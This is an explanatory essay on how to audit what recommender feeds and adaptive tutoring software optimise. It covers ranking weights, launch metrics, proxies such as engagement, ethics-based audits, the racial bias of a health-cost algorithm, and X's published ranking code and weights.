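# Auditing the objectives of adaptive learning and recommender systems

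## What are these systems told to optimise?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts, videos or products, for each user of a service. Social media feeds, video sites, online shops and music services all use them. An adaptive learning system is educational software that chooses exercises, hints or pace based on a student's earlier responses. Both kinds of software must compare the many things a person could see or do next and pick a few. Most large systems compare these options using an objective function, a formula whose value the system tries to make as large as possible.

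The formula a system optimises reflects somebody's idea of what is good for the user, the operator or the public. Anyone who wants to know whether a feed serves its readers or a tutoring program teaches has to find out what the formula contains, who chose it and how it developed.

### From candidates to a ranked feed

A large platform may hold billions of items, too many to examine closely at every visit. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre, divides selection into four stages. The platform removes items that break its rules (moderation). A fast, rough search picks out plausible items (candidate generation), a model scores each candidate (ranking), and a last set of rules rearranges the result (re-ranking). On Instagram's Explore page, according to Meta's *Scaling Instagram Explore recommendations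 system* (2023), a light model narrows thousands of candidates to the best 100, and a heavier model scores those.

Most of the objective sits in the ranking stage. For each item, the model predicts how likely this particular user is to click, like, reply and so on. The system multiplies each prediction by a number, the ranking weight, and adds up the results:

score = w1·P(like) + w2·P(reply) + w3·E[watch time]

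P is a probability and E is an expected amount. A term can also lower an item's score, as in Meta's version, which subtracts the predicted chance that the user will ask to see less of something. *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the same weighted sum at Pinterest, where the system scores about 2,000 candidates per request. Operators like this design because they can change a weight without retraining the model that makes the predictions.

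An invented example shows how much one weight can matter. Suppose a system can show a user either a photo of a garden or a post about a parking dispute. The weight on likes is 1, and each second of expected watch time adds 0.01.

| Post | P(like) | P(reply) | Expected watch time | Score, reply weight 1 | Score, reply weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garden photo | 0.20 | 0.01 | 10 s | 0.31 | 0.35 |
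| Parking dispute | 0.05 | 0.08 | 12 s | 0.25 | 0.57 |

Raising the reply weight from 1 to 5 moves the dispute post ahead of the garden post and into first place, even though the posts, the user and the predictions stay the same. The order flips at a weight of about 1.86.

When Facebook introduced emoji reactions, it gave each one five times the weight of a thumbs-up (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023, *Choosing the Right Weights*). Internal evidence at the company linked the angry reaction's high weight to more misinformation, toxicity and low-quality content.

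Re-ranking rules can change the order that the scores produce. Meta's rules can push down possibly harmful items, or stop several posts by one author from appearing in a row. If the gardener had also posted the item just above, the second kind of rule could put the parking dispute next even with a reply weight of 1. Some systems have no visible weighted sum. Moehring and colleagues describe a design in which the operator assigns a value to each type of past behaviour, such as a follow or a like, and trains a neural network on those labels to produce a single score. The operator's value judgement is then in the training data, so an auditor who looked only for ranking weights would miss it.

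### From answers to the next exercise

Tutoring software relies mainly on an estimate of what the student knows. Nobody can observe that knowledge directly, so the software estimates it from the student's right and wrong answers.

Item response theory is one common method. It places students and questions on a single scale, with θ for the student's ability and b for the question's difficulty. In its simplest form,

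P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

A student whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and a student whose ability is one unit higher has a 73% chance. The software raises θ, its estimate of the student's ability, after each correct answer and lowers it after each wrong one.

Bayesian knowledge tracing instead treats each skill as either learned or not yet learned, and keeps a running probability that the student has learned it. The method needs a starting probability and three further numbers: the chance of learning the skill at each practice step, the chance of a slip (a wrong answer despite knowing) and the chance of a lucky guess. Say the current probability is 0.40, with a slip chance of 0.10, a guess chance of 0.20 and a learning chance of 0.10. After a correct answer, Bayes' rule gives

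0.40 × 0.90 / (0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.20) = 0.75

and the chance that the student learned something from the step itself lifts this to 0.775. After a wrong answer the estimate would have dropped to about 0.17.

The software needs a teaching rule to decide what a student does next based on the estimate. Under mastery learning, a student practises one skill until the estimate passes a threshold, say 0.95, and then moves on. With the numbers above, three correct answers in a row are enough to pass 0.95, and two are enough to pass 0.90. The threshold is therefore similar to a ranking weight in a feed, because somebody had to pick it and it sets a trade-off, in this case between speed and certainty.

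A working system combines several such rules. *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* (Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues, 2025) describes the practice software of CK-12, an American non-profit that offers free school materials. The software uses item response theory to find a question near the student's current level. If the first answer is wrong, it shows one piece of help, such as a hint or a definition, and the student tries again. The first answer updates the ability estimate, and the session ends after ten correct responses or when the questions run out. People wrote those rules, but the software learns from data which hint or explanation works best for each question, on average across students. Which help is best depends on the outcome being maximised, because the help that most improved a student's second attempt was not always the help that most improved performance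 on later questions.

### Stated objective, implemented objective and launch metric

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which grew out of a workshop with staff from seven major platforms, distinguishes four levels at which a platform can "optimise for" something. Companies and teams have topline goals, such as daily users or revenue. Teams also have goals that they measure over six to twelve months against a group of users who did not receive the new features. Platforms use short experiments, typically of one or two weeks, to decide whether to launch a given change. The lowest level is the predictions inside the ranking formula.

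The operator's public account also matters in an audit, and most of what follows uses three terms. The *stated objective* is what the operator says the system is for. The *implemented objective* is the training labels, formula, weights and rules used in production. The *launch metric* is the measure the operator uses in experiments to decide which changes to keep.

A company's system can be described in very different ways without any of the descriptions being false. Milli and colleagues quote TikTok's statement that it weights behaviours "based on their value to a user", and also give the formula from leaked TikTok documents, a weighted sum of predicted likes, comments, plays and playing time. Moehring and colleagues report that the system's two key metrics are retention (whether people come back) and time spent. These descriptions can all be true, because "value to a user" is compatible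 with almost any set of weights. Meta's wording varies in the same way. On its *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system* page, Meta says that it ranks content higher if it will "provide more value for you". On its *Instagram Explore AI system* page, about a neighbouring part of the app, it refers to the likelihood of engagement such as likes and saves.

The launch metric is the easiest of the three to overlook, and it can steer a system whose formula looks harmless. For example, a video site might rank videos only by a quality rating and the predicted answer to "was this worth your time?", but use minutes watched per user as its launch metric. Over a year, its engineers test 200 changes to the weights, candidate sources and re-ranking rules, and keep the ones that raise minutes watched. The system drifts towards longer sessions as a result, but someone reading the formula couldn't tell why,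 because watch time was never added to it.

Real platforms have the tools to do this. Meta says Explore has "literally hundreds of tunable parameters", and one way to set them is an automated search. Engineers specify the parameters, a goal metric and how far other metrics may worsen, and the search finds the values. Meta's *Journey to 1000 models* (2025) describes constant experimentation across Instagram, including on how much weight a given prediction gets. Zhou and colleagues report that Pinterest, too, has usually chosen its weights through offline analysis and repeated live experiments. Besides the launch metric, employees also draw on user surveys and their own judgement when they set weights, as Milli and colleagues note.

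The length of an experiment matters as well as the metric. Cunningham and colleagues cite a case where YouTube ranked trashy, tabloid-like videos lower. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was up relative to users who did not get the change. A team that judged the change on watch time after two weeks would probably have rejected it.

AI agents now make some of these changes at YouTube. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Recommendation System*, describe a ranking model that learns to maximise a reward computed from users' behaviour, while live tests on "north star" business metrics determine which version of the model is kept. They warn that a good score on the reward does not guarantee a good result on those metrics. Agents built on Google's Gemini models propose changes to the whole set-up, including the code that defines the reward. One agent-written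 reward added a signal for whether the user is actively engaging with content on the site. In live tests, it raised a YouTube-wide metric by 0.05% and a metric for one part of the site by 0.17%. The agents run on the order of 100 experiments a week, compared with about one to ten for engineers working by hand. People supply the initial idea and review the results. *RecHarness* (2026) lists several other systems in which AI agents write and test changes to recommenders.

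In such an arrangement, the platform can adjust the reward like any other part of the system, while the business metrics stay the same. An auditor's list of the metrics would probably stay accurate longer than a copy of the reward formula, which could quickly go out of date. Moehring and colleagues ask platforms to publish both the weights in the formula and the metrics they use to judge their product teams.

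### Proxies, and two meanings of engagement

These formulas contain proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for value or learning, which nobody can measure directly. Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement*, a report on a 2020 workshop, traces how the proxies changed. Recommenders in the mid-1990s asked people to rate what they read. Getting a rating for every item was difficult, so designers turned to clicks and purchases. Early news recommenders treated a click on a headline as a sign that the reader valued the article, but readers could click without valuing it, and this led to clickbait.

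Richer signals narrow the gap but don't close it. Trattner (2026) points out in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* that a person may finish a video out of enjoyment, out of fear or to check whether it is true. Watch time alone cannot reliably separate these reasons. The system's own choices also affect the data. In *Beyond Raw Engagement*, a paper on Netflix, Chen (2026) observes that raw views and clicks depend on a title's quality, but also on the model's behaviour, how the screen presents the title and how large an audience it reached.

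Milli and colleagues model the choice of proxies mathematically. They score each behaviour on how well it indicates that the user values the item on reflection ("value-faithfulness"), how noisy the system's predictions of it are, and how hard it is for producers to manipulate. If producers do not adapt their content, the best weight for the user is proportional to value-faithfulness divided by the variance of the prediction. For example, if a survey answer is twice as faithful as a click but its prediction has four times the variance, it should get half the click's weight. A small weight on survey answers is therefore weak evidence that an operator does not care what users say.

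The most common proxy is engagement, which means different things on a feed and in a classroom. On a feed, Cunningham and colleagues define it as an action that a user takes on an item, such as a click, like, comment or period of watching. In education, it usually also covers attention, interest and mental effort, which software can only estimate from completed sessions, response times or requests for hints. More time on a video site means more advertising to sell, but more time on a set of chemistry questions may mean that a student is either absorbed or stuck. Completion is a somewhat better sign at CK-12, because finishing a session normally takes ten correct answers, but easier questions or hints that give the answer away would also raise completion rates.

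### Sixteen things a platform might want

A recommender can also serve many objectives besides engagement. In *Recommendation Power*, Franck and Peitz (2026), a legal scholar and an economist at the University of Mannheim, list sixteen kinds of objective that can guide a platform's recommendations. One is independent advice, which they use as a benchmark, and the other fifteen are motives for systematically departing from it.

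| Group | Objectives |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | Independent advice |
| Immediate value capture | Third-party transaction monetisation; own-offer monetisation; end-user surplus extraction; sponsored recommendation; advertising inventory generation; preference learning |
| Future value creation | Engagement and retention; perception shaping; operational demand steering; ecosystem dependence; preserving the gateway |
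| Influence, welfare and integrity | Third-party persuasion; ideological and social influence; welfare and public interest; platform integrity and safety |

Engagement and retention share one entry here, classed as an investment in future value and separate from the production of advertising space. Several other entries would be hard to spot in a formula. For example, a shop might rank its own brand higher, and a video site might show an unfamiliar clip to find out whether a viewer likes it. Both depart from independent advice, for quite different reasons, and both could do so through an ordinary-looking weight or rule.

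A companion paper, *Foreclosure and Exploitation through Recommendation Power* (Franck and Peitz, 2026), shows how one number can set the balance between buyers' and sellers' interests. Suppose a shop scores each offer as v − αp, where v is the offer's estimated value to the user, p is its price and α is a weight. Take two invented pairs of headphones, one worth 50 to the user at a price of 40, the other worth 44 at a price of 30. With α at 0, the more expensive pair ranks first, with a score of 50 against 44. With α at 1, the score is the buyer's gain after paying, and the cheaper pair ranks first, with 14 against 10. If all offers cost the same to supply, α = 2 − 1/λ, where λ is the share of weight given to buyers' gains and the rest goes to sellers' gains. Full weight on buyers gives an α of 1, and equal weight gives 0. If buyers count for less than sellers, α is negative, and a higher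 price moves an offer up the list.

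## What kinds of claim can an ethics-based audit check?

Choosing a ranking weight, a mastery threshold or a launch metric is partly an ethical decision, and ethics-based auditing is one way to examine it. Mökander (2023), in *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*, defines such auditing as a structured process for assessing whether an entity's past or present behaviour is consistent with predefined ethics principles. The entity can be a person, an organisation or a piece of software. A company may adopt a government's guidelines as its principles or write its own. The auditors report how well the entity's behaviour matches these principles, which leaves open whether the principles are good.

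Auditors can examine a system's purpose, its code or its effects. For a video feed, they can ask why the operator rewards watch time, read the code that computes the score, and measure what people watch. Code can be free of bugs and still maximise the wrong quantity. Supporters of ethics-based auditing recommend examining all three together, because most serious failures come from flawed requirements and relatively few from coding errors.

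The same supporters concede that words like "fairness" have several definitions, some of which exclude each other. They add that developers change software constantly, so auditors struggle to check it against a fixed specification, and that controlled tests give limited evidence of live behaviour. Auditors also depend on operators for access, and operators may cheat, as Volkswagen did when it installed software that manipulated exhaust gases during emissions tests. Even a flawless audit would not show how to rank conflicting values.

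### An internal audit, stage by stage

Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, set out a procedure called SMACTR, after its five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. A company's own staff carry it out before launching a product, comparing the product with the company's declared principles. One of the paper's examples is an invented firm that builds a smile detector to trigger a photo booth's camera.

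In the scoping stage, the auditors review the product's purpose and likely social impact and confirm which principles apply. The booth looks harmless, since the worst outcome seems to be an annoyed customer. During mapping, the auditors record who builds and decides what, interview the engineers, and start a failure modes and effects analysis, a safety-engineering method for listing foreseeable failures. They find at this stage that the booth will work badly for some autistic people and for people whose culture treats smiling more formally.

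In the artifact collection stage, the auditors gather documents, including a model card (how a model was built, what it is for and how well it performs) and a datasheet (where its data came from). The smile detector's datasheet shows that 77.8% of the faces in its training data belong to people aged 45 or under. In the testing stage, the auditors try to make the system fail and rate each risk by likelihood and severity. In the reflection stage, they compare the results with the principles and agree on fixes with the engineers. They also file a design history so that later readers can reconstruct the key decisions. The firm might retrain the smile detector on more varied faces and leave the automatic trigger off by default. A second invented project, a tool that screens for child abuse, might be cancelled.

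Auditors would probably learn more about a recommender's objective from the interviews than from the model card, because the launch metric appears in team goals and experiment reviews. Raji and colleagues tell auditors to note what the metrics leave out and to identify the values behind them. They describe the work as "boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", which is good in an audit but hard to fit to the pace of a large platform. Where AI agents keep rewriting the reward, as at YouTube, a design history could be out of date within weeks.

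### An audit at AstraZeneca

Few published accounts describe ethics-based audits from the inside. For *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (2022), Mökander and Floridi followed the drug company AstraZeneca for 12 months as it prepared for and underwent such an audit. They sat in on meetings, read working documents and interviewed 18 people. AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctoral studentship, although the article states that the research was academically independent.

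An outside professional services firm did the audit in late 2021. The baseline was five principles that AstraZeneca had published a year earlier, including that its use of data and AI should be fair, accountable, and explainable and transparent. The auditors examined the company's governance as a whole and then looked closely at selected projects. They relied on interviews and sample documents, and did not review source code, data sets or model outputs. One employee said about the paperwork questions, "I don't see what this has to do with AI?" The audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 person-hours, which is a lot for what Mökander and Floridi call a relatively light-touch exercise.

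Much of the difficulty was organisational. AstraZeneca had no full inventory of its AI systems, so the auditors relied on the business to choose projects for close review. Some parts of the company had still not heard of the document that turned the principles into working rules. Neither AstraZeneca nor the auditors could fully see how suppliers had trained the software the company bought, and one employee had asked a partner for the training data without success. A school that buys an adaptive learning system is likely to have the same trouble finding out how it was trained.

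Mökander and Floridi conclude that an audit of processes can verify claims about a company's quality management, but not claims about the effects of a self-learning system over time. AstraZeneca's auditors could establish that a team had a procedure for checking fairness, but they had collected no evidence on whether the team's model treated people fairly.

### Four claims about an objective

Suppose a video site says, "We rank videos by how worthwhile our viewers find them." That sentence contains or implies four claims, and each requires different evidence.

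| Claim | On the video site | Evidence that would count | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence: the objective exists as described | The company surveys viewers and uses predicted answers in its formula | Design documents, label definitions, code, matching accounts from staff | Documents and interviews, or source code |
| Operation: it is what actually runs | That formula orders the videos today, and teams keep the changes that raise survey scores | Live settings, logged scores, records of launch decisions | Production systems and experiment records |
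| Measurement: it measures what it is said to measure | The survey answers track how worthwhile viewers find the videos | Comparison with an independent measure, overall and within groups of users | Scores linked to data on outcomes |
| Value: it is the right thing to pursue | A video site ought to maximise what viewers find worthwhile | Reasons, which facts can strengthen or weaken | Records of the decision, and the people who made it or live with it |

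Existence claims are the easiest to check, and AstraZeneca's auditors mostly checked claims of this kind. But a document can accurately describe a formula that never went live. Published source code, such as X's, can likewise support an existence claim without proving that the company's servers run the same code and settings.

To test an operation claim, auditors could sample logged requests, recompute each score from the stored predictions and the documented weights, and compare the resulting order with what users saw. In the earlier example, a documented reply weight of 1 puts the garden photo above the parking dispute. If the logs show the dispute on top, either the live weight is higher or a re-ranking rule changed the order, and the auditors can ask which. They would also need the records of past experiments to identify the launch metric.

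Raji and colleagues note that external auditors can usually see only a model's outputs, because companies often protect training data and internal models as trade secrets. Black-box access means access to inputs and outputs without the code, models or settings. It can sometimes refute an operation claim. For example, if an operator says that replies play no part in its ranking, an experiment that adds only replies might show that they do. Confirming a particular formula is harder, since many formulas produce similar rankings. The operator may also control the interface the auditor uses, so *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) proposes checking an official audit interface against an independent source of data.

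Checking a measurement claim requires information about what happened to people afterwards. A hospital or school may have that information when the software's maker does not, so more access to the software does not always help.

### A faulty target: health costs for health need

The best-known failure of a measurement claim comes from American health care. Hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so an algorithm scores patients and those with the highest scores get priority. By industry estimates, such tools cover about 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used.

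The algorithm's stated goal was to identify patients with complex health needs. Its training label, the quantity it learned to predict, was a patient's total medical costs in the coming year. The researchers obtained scores, insurance claims and medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital, covering 2013 to 2015. They asked whether patients with the same score were equally ill. If H is a patient's health and R is the risk score, an unbiased score satisfies

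E[H | R, Black] = E[H | R, White]

The equation did not hold. At the 97th percentile, where the hospital automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Counting diagnoses can miss illness because a diagnosis requires a visit to a doctor, but laboratory results and vital signs also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes and higher blood pressure than White patients with the same scores. The researchers then simulated a programme without the gap by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it. This raised the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

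The same algorithm looked sound as a predictor of cost. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. But Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, probably in part because of barriers to reaching care and lower trust in it. Even without race as an input, the algorithm reproduced this inequality by predicting spending accurately.

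To isolate the effect of the label, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way but on different labels, then compared the patients each model ranked in the top 3%.

| What the model predicts | Share of all costs in its top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in its top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
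| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model was reasonably good at finding costly and sick patients, yet the share of Black patients nearly doubled from the first row to the last. Doctors could override the score, but they made little difference. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that followed the score and otherwise chose at random.

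When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the inputs and the training process but replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

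An audit that checked only existence and operation would probably have passed this system, because its cost-prediction model existed, ran, and predicted costs well. The researchers found the fault because they had medical records to compare with the scores, and they finished their analysis before they had any contact with the manufacturer. A feed that predicts watch time accurately could have the same fault, but few platforms hold data as independent of their own predictions as blood test results are.

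### Why value claims are different

The manufacturer's defence of its label was that the programme existed partly to save money, so it made sense to look for expensive patients. Evidence can bear on this defence. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, such programmes do not lower costs overall, and work mainly by preventing the acute crises that put people in hospital. By the manufacturer's own reasoning, avoidable costs would therefore have been a better target than total costs.

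Choosing between avoidable costs and chronic conditions is harder, because two people can accept every number in the table and still disagree about whether scarce places should go to patients heading for a costly crisis or to those with the most illness. More data might change one person's mind, but they could also keep disagreeing without either having misread anything. In contrast, a log or a settings file can show that one side is wrong about an existence or operation claim, and data can do the same for a measurement claim once the parties have agreed what "health need" means.

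Ethics-based auditors assess conduct against principles that somebody has already chosen. They can test an objective against a company's principles, and those principles against a wider code, but each test needs an existing standard. An audit cannot determine which standard to start from, so at some point a person or an institution has to adopt one.

Objective moral truths may exist, but auditors have no agreed procedure for establishing them that is comparable to recomputing a score from a log. Value judgements also enter measurement claims, because someone has to define "health need" or "learning" before anyone can measure it. This is a reason to write the definition down before testing. Where the law forbids an objective, the law supplies the standard, and auditors can check compliance much as they would with any other rule.

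Auditors can still check a lot when a claim is about value. If a tutoring program's maker set the mastery threshold at 0.95 instead of 0.90, auditors can check whether that choice is consistent with the company's promise to respect students' time, and whether the company applies the same threshold to every subject. If the company's reason is that students who stop at 0.90 soon forget the skill, auditors can ask for the data and find out whether anyone tried other thresholds. They can also establish who made the decision, whether that person had the authority, whether teachers had a say, and what happened to objections. These checks can reveal that nobody remembers making the choice or that it rests on a false belief, but they can't settle whether the extra certainty is worth the extra practice.

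### Do audits give cover to bad practice?

Critics worry that audits may make matters worse. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of audits of forensic DNA software, uses the term "audit washing" for audits that lend credibility to an inadequate system. It points to research on New York City's Local Law 144, which covers AI hiring tools, according to which an audit might satisfy the law without fully assessing bias. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) recounts how HireVue, which sells AI hiring software, commissioned an audit from ORCAA, the author Cathy O'Neil's firm. The audit covered one narrow use, but HireVue presented the result as though it showed the company had done nothing wrong.

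A common response is to have an outside firm do the audit. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) argues that reliance on internal audits invites assurances that nobody can verify, and that common standards and the involvement of affected people are valuable only if third-party audits support them. Independent auditors are less tempted to flatter the company, but independence does little about scope, since ORCAA and AstraZeneca's auditor were both outside firms. *Addressing the regulatory gap* also notes that outside audits in finance can become "ceremonial" when a company's internal controls reduce them to a ritual. Laws can make audits mandatory, as the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) does by requiring yearly independent audits of very large platforms, but somebody still has to decide what the auditors test.

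Raji and colleagues accept that internal auditors share an interest with the company they examine and that their work can turn into reputation management. They still defend internal auditing as one check among several, because insiders can see more, act before launch, and leave documents that outsiders can use later. AstraZeneca's experience gives this some support. Managers there discussed the principles with their teams and built procedures for following them because an audit was coming, although some staff worried that the audit was becoming an end in itself.

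Outsiders often can't read these documents. *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing* (2024), based on interviews with 34 people in seven countries, found that ethics audits tend to lack external reporting, robust stakeholder involvement and measures of success. Publication would not prevent a bad audit, but it would make it harder to pass off evidence for one claim as evidence for another. For example, if a published report listed the claims the auditors tested, the claims they didn't test and the access they had, a company would find it much harder to advertise a review of its paperwork as proof that its objective is sound.

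## What do documents and source code show about the objective?

### Documents that record what a system optimises

Most standard documents about AI systems mainly describe the model or its data rather than the objective. A model card, like the one the smile detector's auditors collected, gives a stated objective in its entry on purpose, and its performance measures show what the developers counted as success. A datasheet is most useful where an operator assigns a value to each past behaviour and trains a network on the results, because it is the natural place to record who set those values.

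*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert and colleagues, 2022) proposed a format for documenting a system's objective. In reinforcement learning, software tries actions and adjusts itself to earn more of a numerical reward. A Reward Report records what such a system optimises, why its designers chose that, and how the choice changes over time. A related policy paper, *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), argues that every machine learning task has three elements: data, a model and an optimisation problem. Datasheets cover the first, model cards the second, and Reward Reports would cover the third. The paper recommends that designers write the report in advance, so that stakeholders can debate the reward and the kinds of feedback the system will learn from.

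The format also suits feeds that do not use reinforcement learning. According to the policy paper, engineers of ordinary prediction systems often build in by hand the optimisation that reinforcement learning does automatically. In the video site example, the formula contains only a quality rating and a survey prediction, but the engineers keep the changes that raise minutes watched. A good Reward Report for that site would list all three quantities and date each accepted change, so a reader could see why sessions were getting longer.

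A document alone can show at most that a site used a particular formula at some point, since the site might have changed it the week after filing the report. It is still good evidence of what a team intended and why, especially if it was written and dated before a dispute began. Auditors can also compare it with the company's later public statements.

European law requires a much shorter disclosure. Article 27 of the DSA obliges platforms to set out the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language in their terms and conditions, according to Bekavac and Mayer (2026). A platform could probably comply without publishing any numbers. For example, the sentence "we rank posts by how likely you are to like, share or reply to them" names three parameters but doesn't show whether a reply counts as much as a like or ten times as much.

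### Reading X's code backwards

Source code should contain the formula, but outsiders rarely get to read it, so most auditors of recommenders work from outputs. A 2025 review of 176 algorithm audits, cited by Bekavac and Mayer, found only one, an audit of news apps, that inspected source code directly. X is the exception among very large platforms. It published much of its recommender's code in March 2023, when it was still called Twitter, and released a major update in September 2025, which Bekavac and Mayer audited.

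That release runs to about 615,000 lines spread over dozens of services. Reading all of it would take too long and would still miss the settings, prompts and thresholds that X kept back. The researchers therefore worked backwards from what users see:

1. They listed the components that X's own public statements describe as live or recently changed.
2. They opened the code that assembles the finished timeline and followed its connections to each of those components.
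3. They checked reachability, meaning whether the pipeline that serves users ever calls the component, and set aside code that it never calls.
4. They traced every signal upstream until they found its definition or the trail left the release.
5. They graded each component by how much of it an outsider can inspect, and recorded each broken trail as a "dead end".

The researchers used X's statements only to decide where to look. Each finding about the code is based on a file in one archived version, so anyone can check it.

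X rebuilt the feed around a single pipeline in 2025 but left three older pipelines in the repository. The older pipelines refer to 36 parameters that the 2025 release never defines, including the 17 engagement weights of the 2023 ranking system and filters against posts from "competitor" accounts. An auditor who searched the files for suspicious names would have found those filters and might have accused X of running them. Bekavac and Mayer acknowledge that they would have reported such findings themselves without the reachability check.

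Their grades have four levels.

| Grade | What an outsider can see | Example from X |
|---|---|---|
| Fully inspectable | The logic and its numbers | The formula that puts an account's reputation on a scale from 0 to 100 |
| Parameter-dependent | The logic, but not the numbers used in production | The multiplier that lowers posts from accounts the viewer does not follow |
| Interface only | That the system calls a component, and what comes back | The step that attaches a language model's labels to each post |
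| Opaque | A name | The internal table of "evergreen" posts, which get extra routes into the feed |

The released code fully shows some of the steps that determine a post's ranking, but others depend on settings, services and weights outside the release. Suppose a user with a paid blue checkmark writes a reply, and the system considers showing it to someone who does not follow them. Around 35 sources supply posts from outside a viewer's network, but settings outside the code determine which of them run. A filter, fully visible in the code, then removes posts older than 48 hours. An external service adds the author's checkmark status, and an external ranking model called Navi predicts 15 kinds of engagement. The system adds up the predictions using weights that the release does not contain. It then multiplies the sum by 0.75 because the viewer does not follow the author and by 0.75 again because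 the post is a reply. If production uses the default values in the code, these two steps reduce the score to 56.25% of the original sum.

The audit found 13 dead ends in the code that serves users.

| Part of the system | Dead ends | What is missing | What an auditor cannot tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking models | 2 | The models, their full inputs and what they learned | How the system arrives at its predictions |
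| Reputation and interest scores | 2 | Job settings, data and the services that supply the scores | How much reputation and similar interests count |
| Language model labels | 3 | Prompts, definitions and category codes | How a post comes to count as "spam" or "low quality" |
| Curated lists and video | 4 | The sources of the evergreen posts, the evergreen videos and some verification badges, and the code of a video product | Who picks content for extra reach, and how |
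| Settings | 2 | The 30 ranking weights and the on/off switches | Which behaviours the feed rewards, and which components run at all |

The code can still settle, or nearly settle, some questions. One of the labels records whether a post leans left or right politically, and according to a comment in the code, it does not affect recommendations. Bekavac and Mayer found no filter, multiplier or model input in the release that uses the label, which is decent evidence that the comment is true. They also found code that can log how many left-leaning and right-leaning posts each viewer received. Unreleased services could read that log, so the evidence covers only the published code.

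### Thirty weights set to zero

The 30 ranking weights are the closest thing to X's objective, and they all default to 0.0. If the live feed used those defaults, every post would score zero and the formula could not rank anything. The real values must come from a configuration file that X did not include.

An auditor can therefore see which behaviours the system predicts, such as likes, replies and reports, but not which of them it rewards. X's 2025 code is compatible with both orders in the earlier example, where the garden photo came first when the reply weight was 1 and the parking dispute came first when it was 5.

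The permitted range of each weight reveals a little more about the objective. The weight on reports can lie anywhere from −20,000 to 0, so a predicted report can never raise a post's score. Two other weights cannot rise above zero, and the five weights on how long a user lingers cannot fall below it. The remaining 22 can take any value from −10,000 to 10,000, so for most predicted behaviours the code does not show whether X wants more or fewer of them. An optional setting can also multiply the weights by a random factor that changes by user and by day. If X switched it on, an auditor who recomputed scores from the official weights would get slightly wrong scores for every user.

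### The weights of 2023 and 2026

Twitter's first release included a readme file that listed some of the weights. Bekavac and Mayer, drawing on a blog post by the researcher Solomon Messing, report that a reply was worth 27 likes, or 150 if the post's author then engaged with it. CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* has a version of Messing's analysis in which a reply was worth 27 reposts, which equals 54 likes because a like was worth half a repost. The two accounts agree on the figure for a reply that the post's author engaged with. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan noted that Twitter had already updated its table of weights once since the release, so the two figures for a reply may come from different versions of the table. All of these figures are old and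 are not a guide to the current feed.

X has since published much newer code than the version Bekavac and Mayer audited. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, X opened a separate, rewritten repository in January 2026, and its owner, Elon Musk, promised a new release every four weeks. Researchers initially told Engadget that the code did not offer the kind of transparency that would help anyone understand how X works (*X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*, 2026). Bekavac and Mayer left the new repository out because X's help pages still referred to the old one and they had already begun their analysis.

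X released the weights for its ranking algorithm on 13 August 2026. The release made the published codebase 10 to 15 times larger, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Antipov (2026) lists the main weights in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like").

| Predicted action | Weight | Compared with a like |
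|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 1 |
| Repost | 1 | 2 |
| Follow the author | 4 | 8 |
| Reply, quote or send by direct message | 5 | 10 |
| Share by copying the link | 20 | 40 |
| Block the author | −31.2 | −62.4 |
| Tap "not interested" | −43.2 | −86.4 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 | −117.6 |
| Report | −234 | −468 |

X added a note the next day to correct readers who had concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. Each weight multiplies the predicted probability that a particular viewer will take an action, and the average probability of a report is more than a thousand times lower than that of a like. If a viewer has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.005% chance of reporting it, the like adds 0.025 to the score and the report subtracts about 0.012. In a typical case, the report weight therefore has less effect than the like weight, even though it is much larger. Judging how much each action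 affects the score requires knowing roughly how large the predictions are, as well as the weights.

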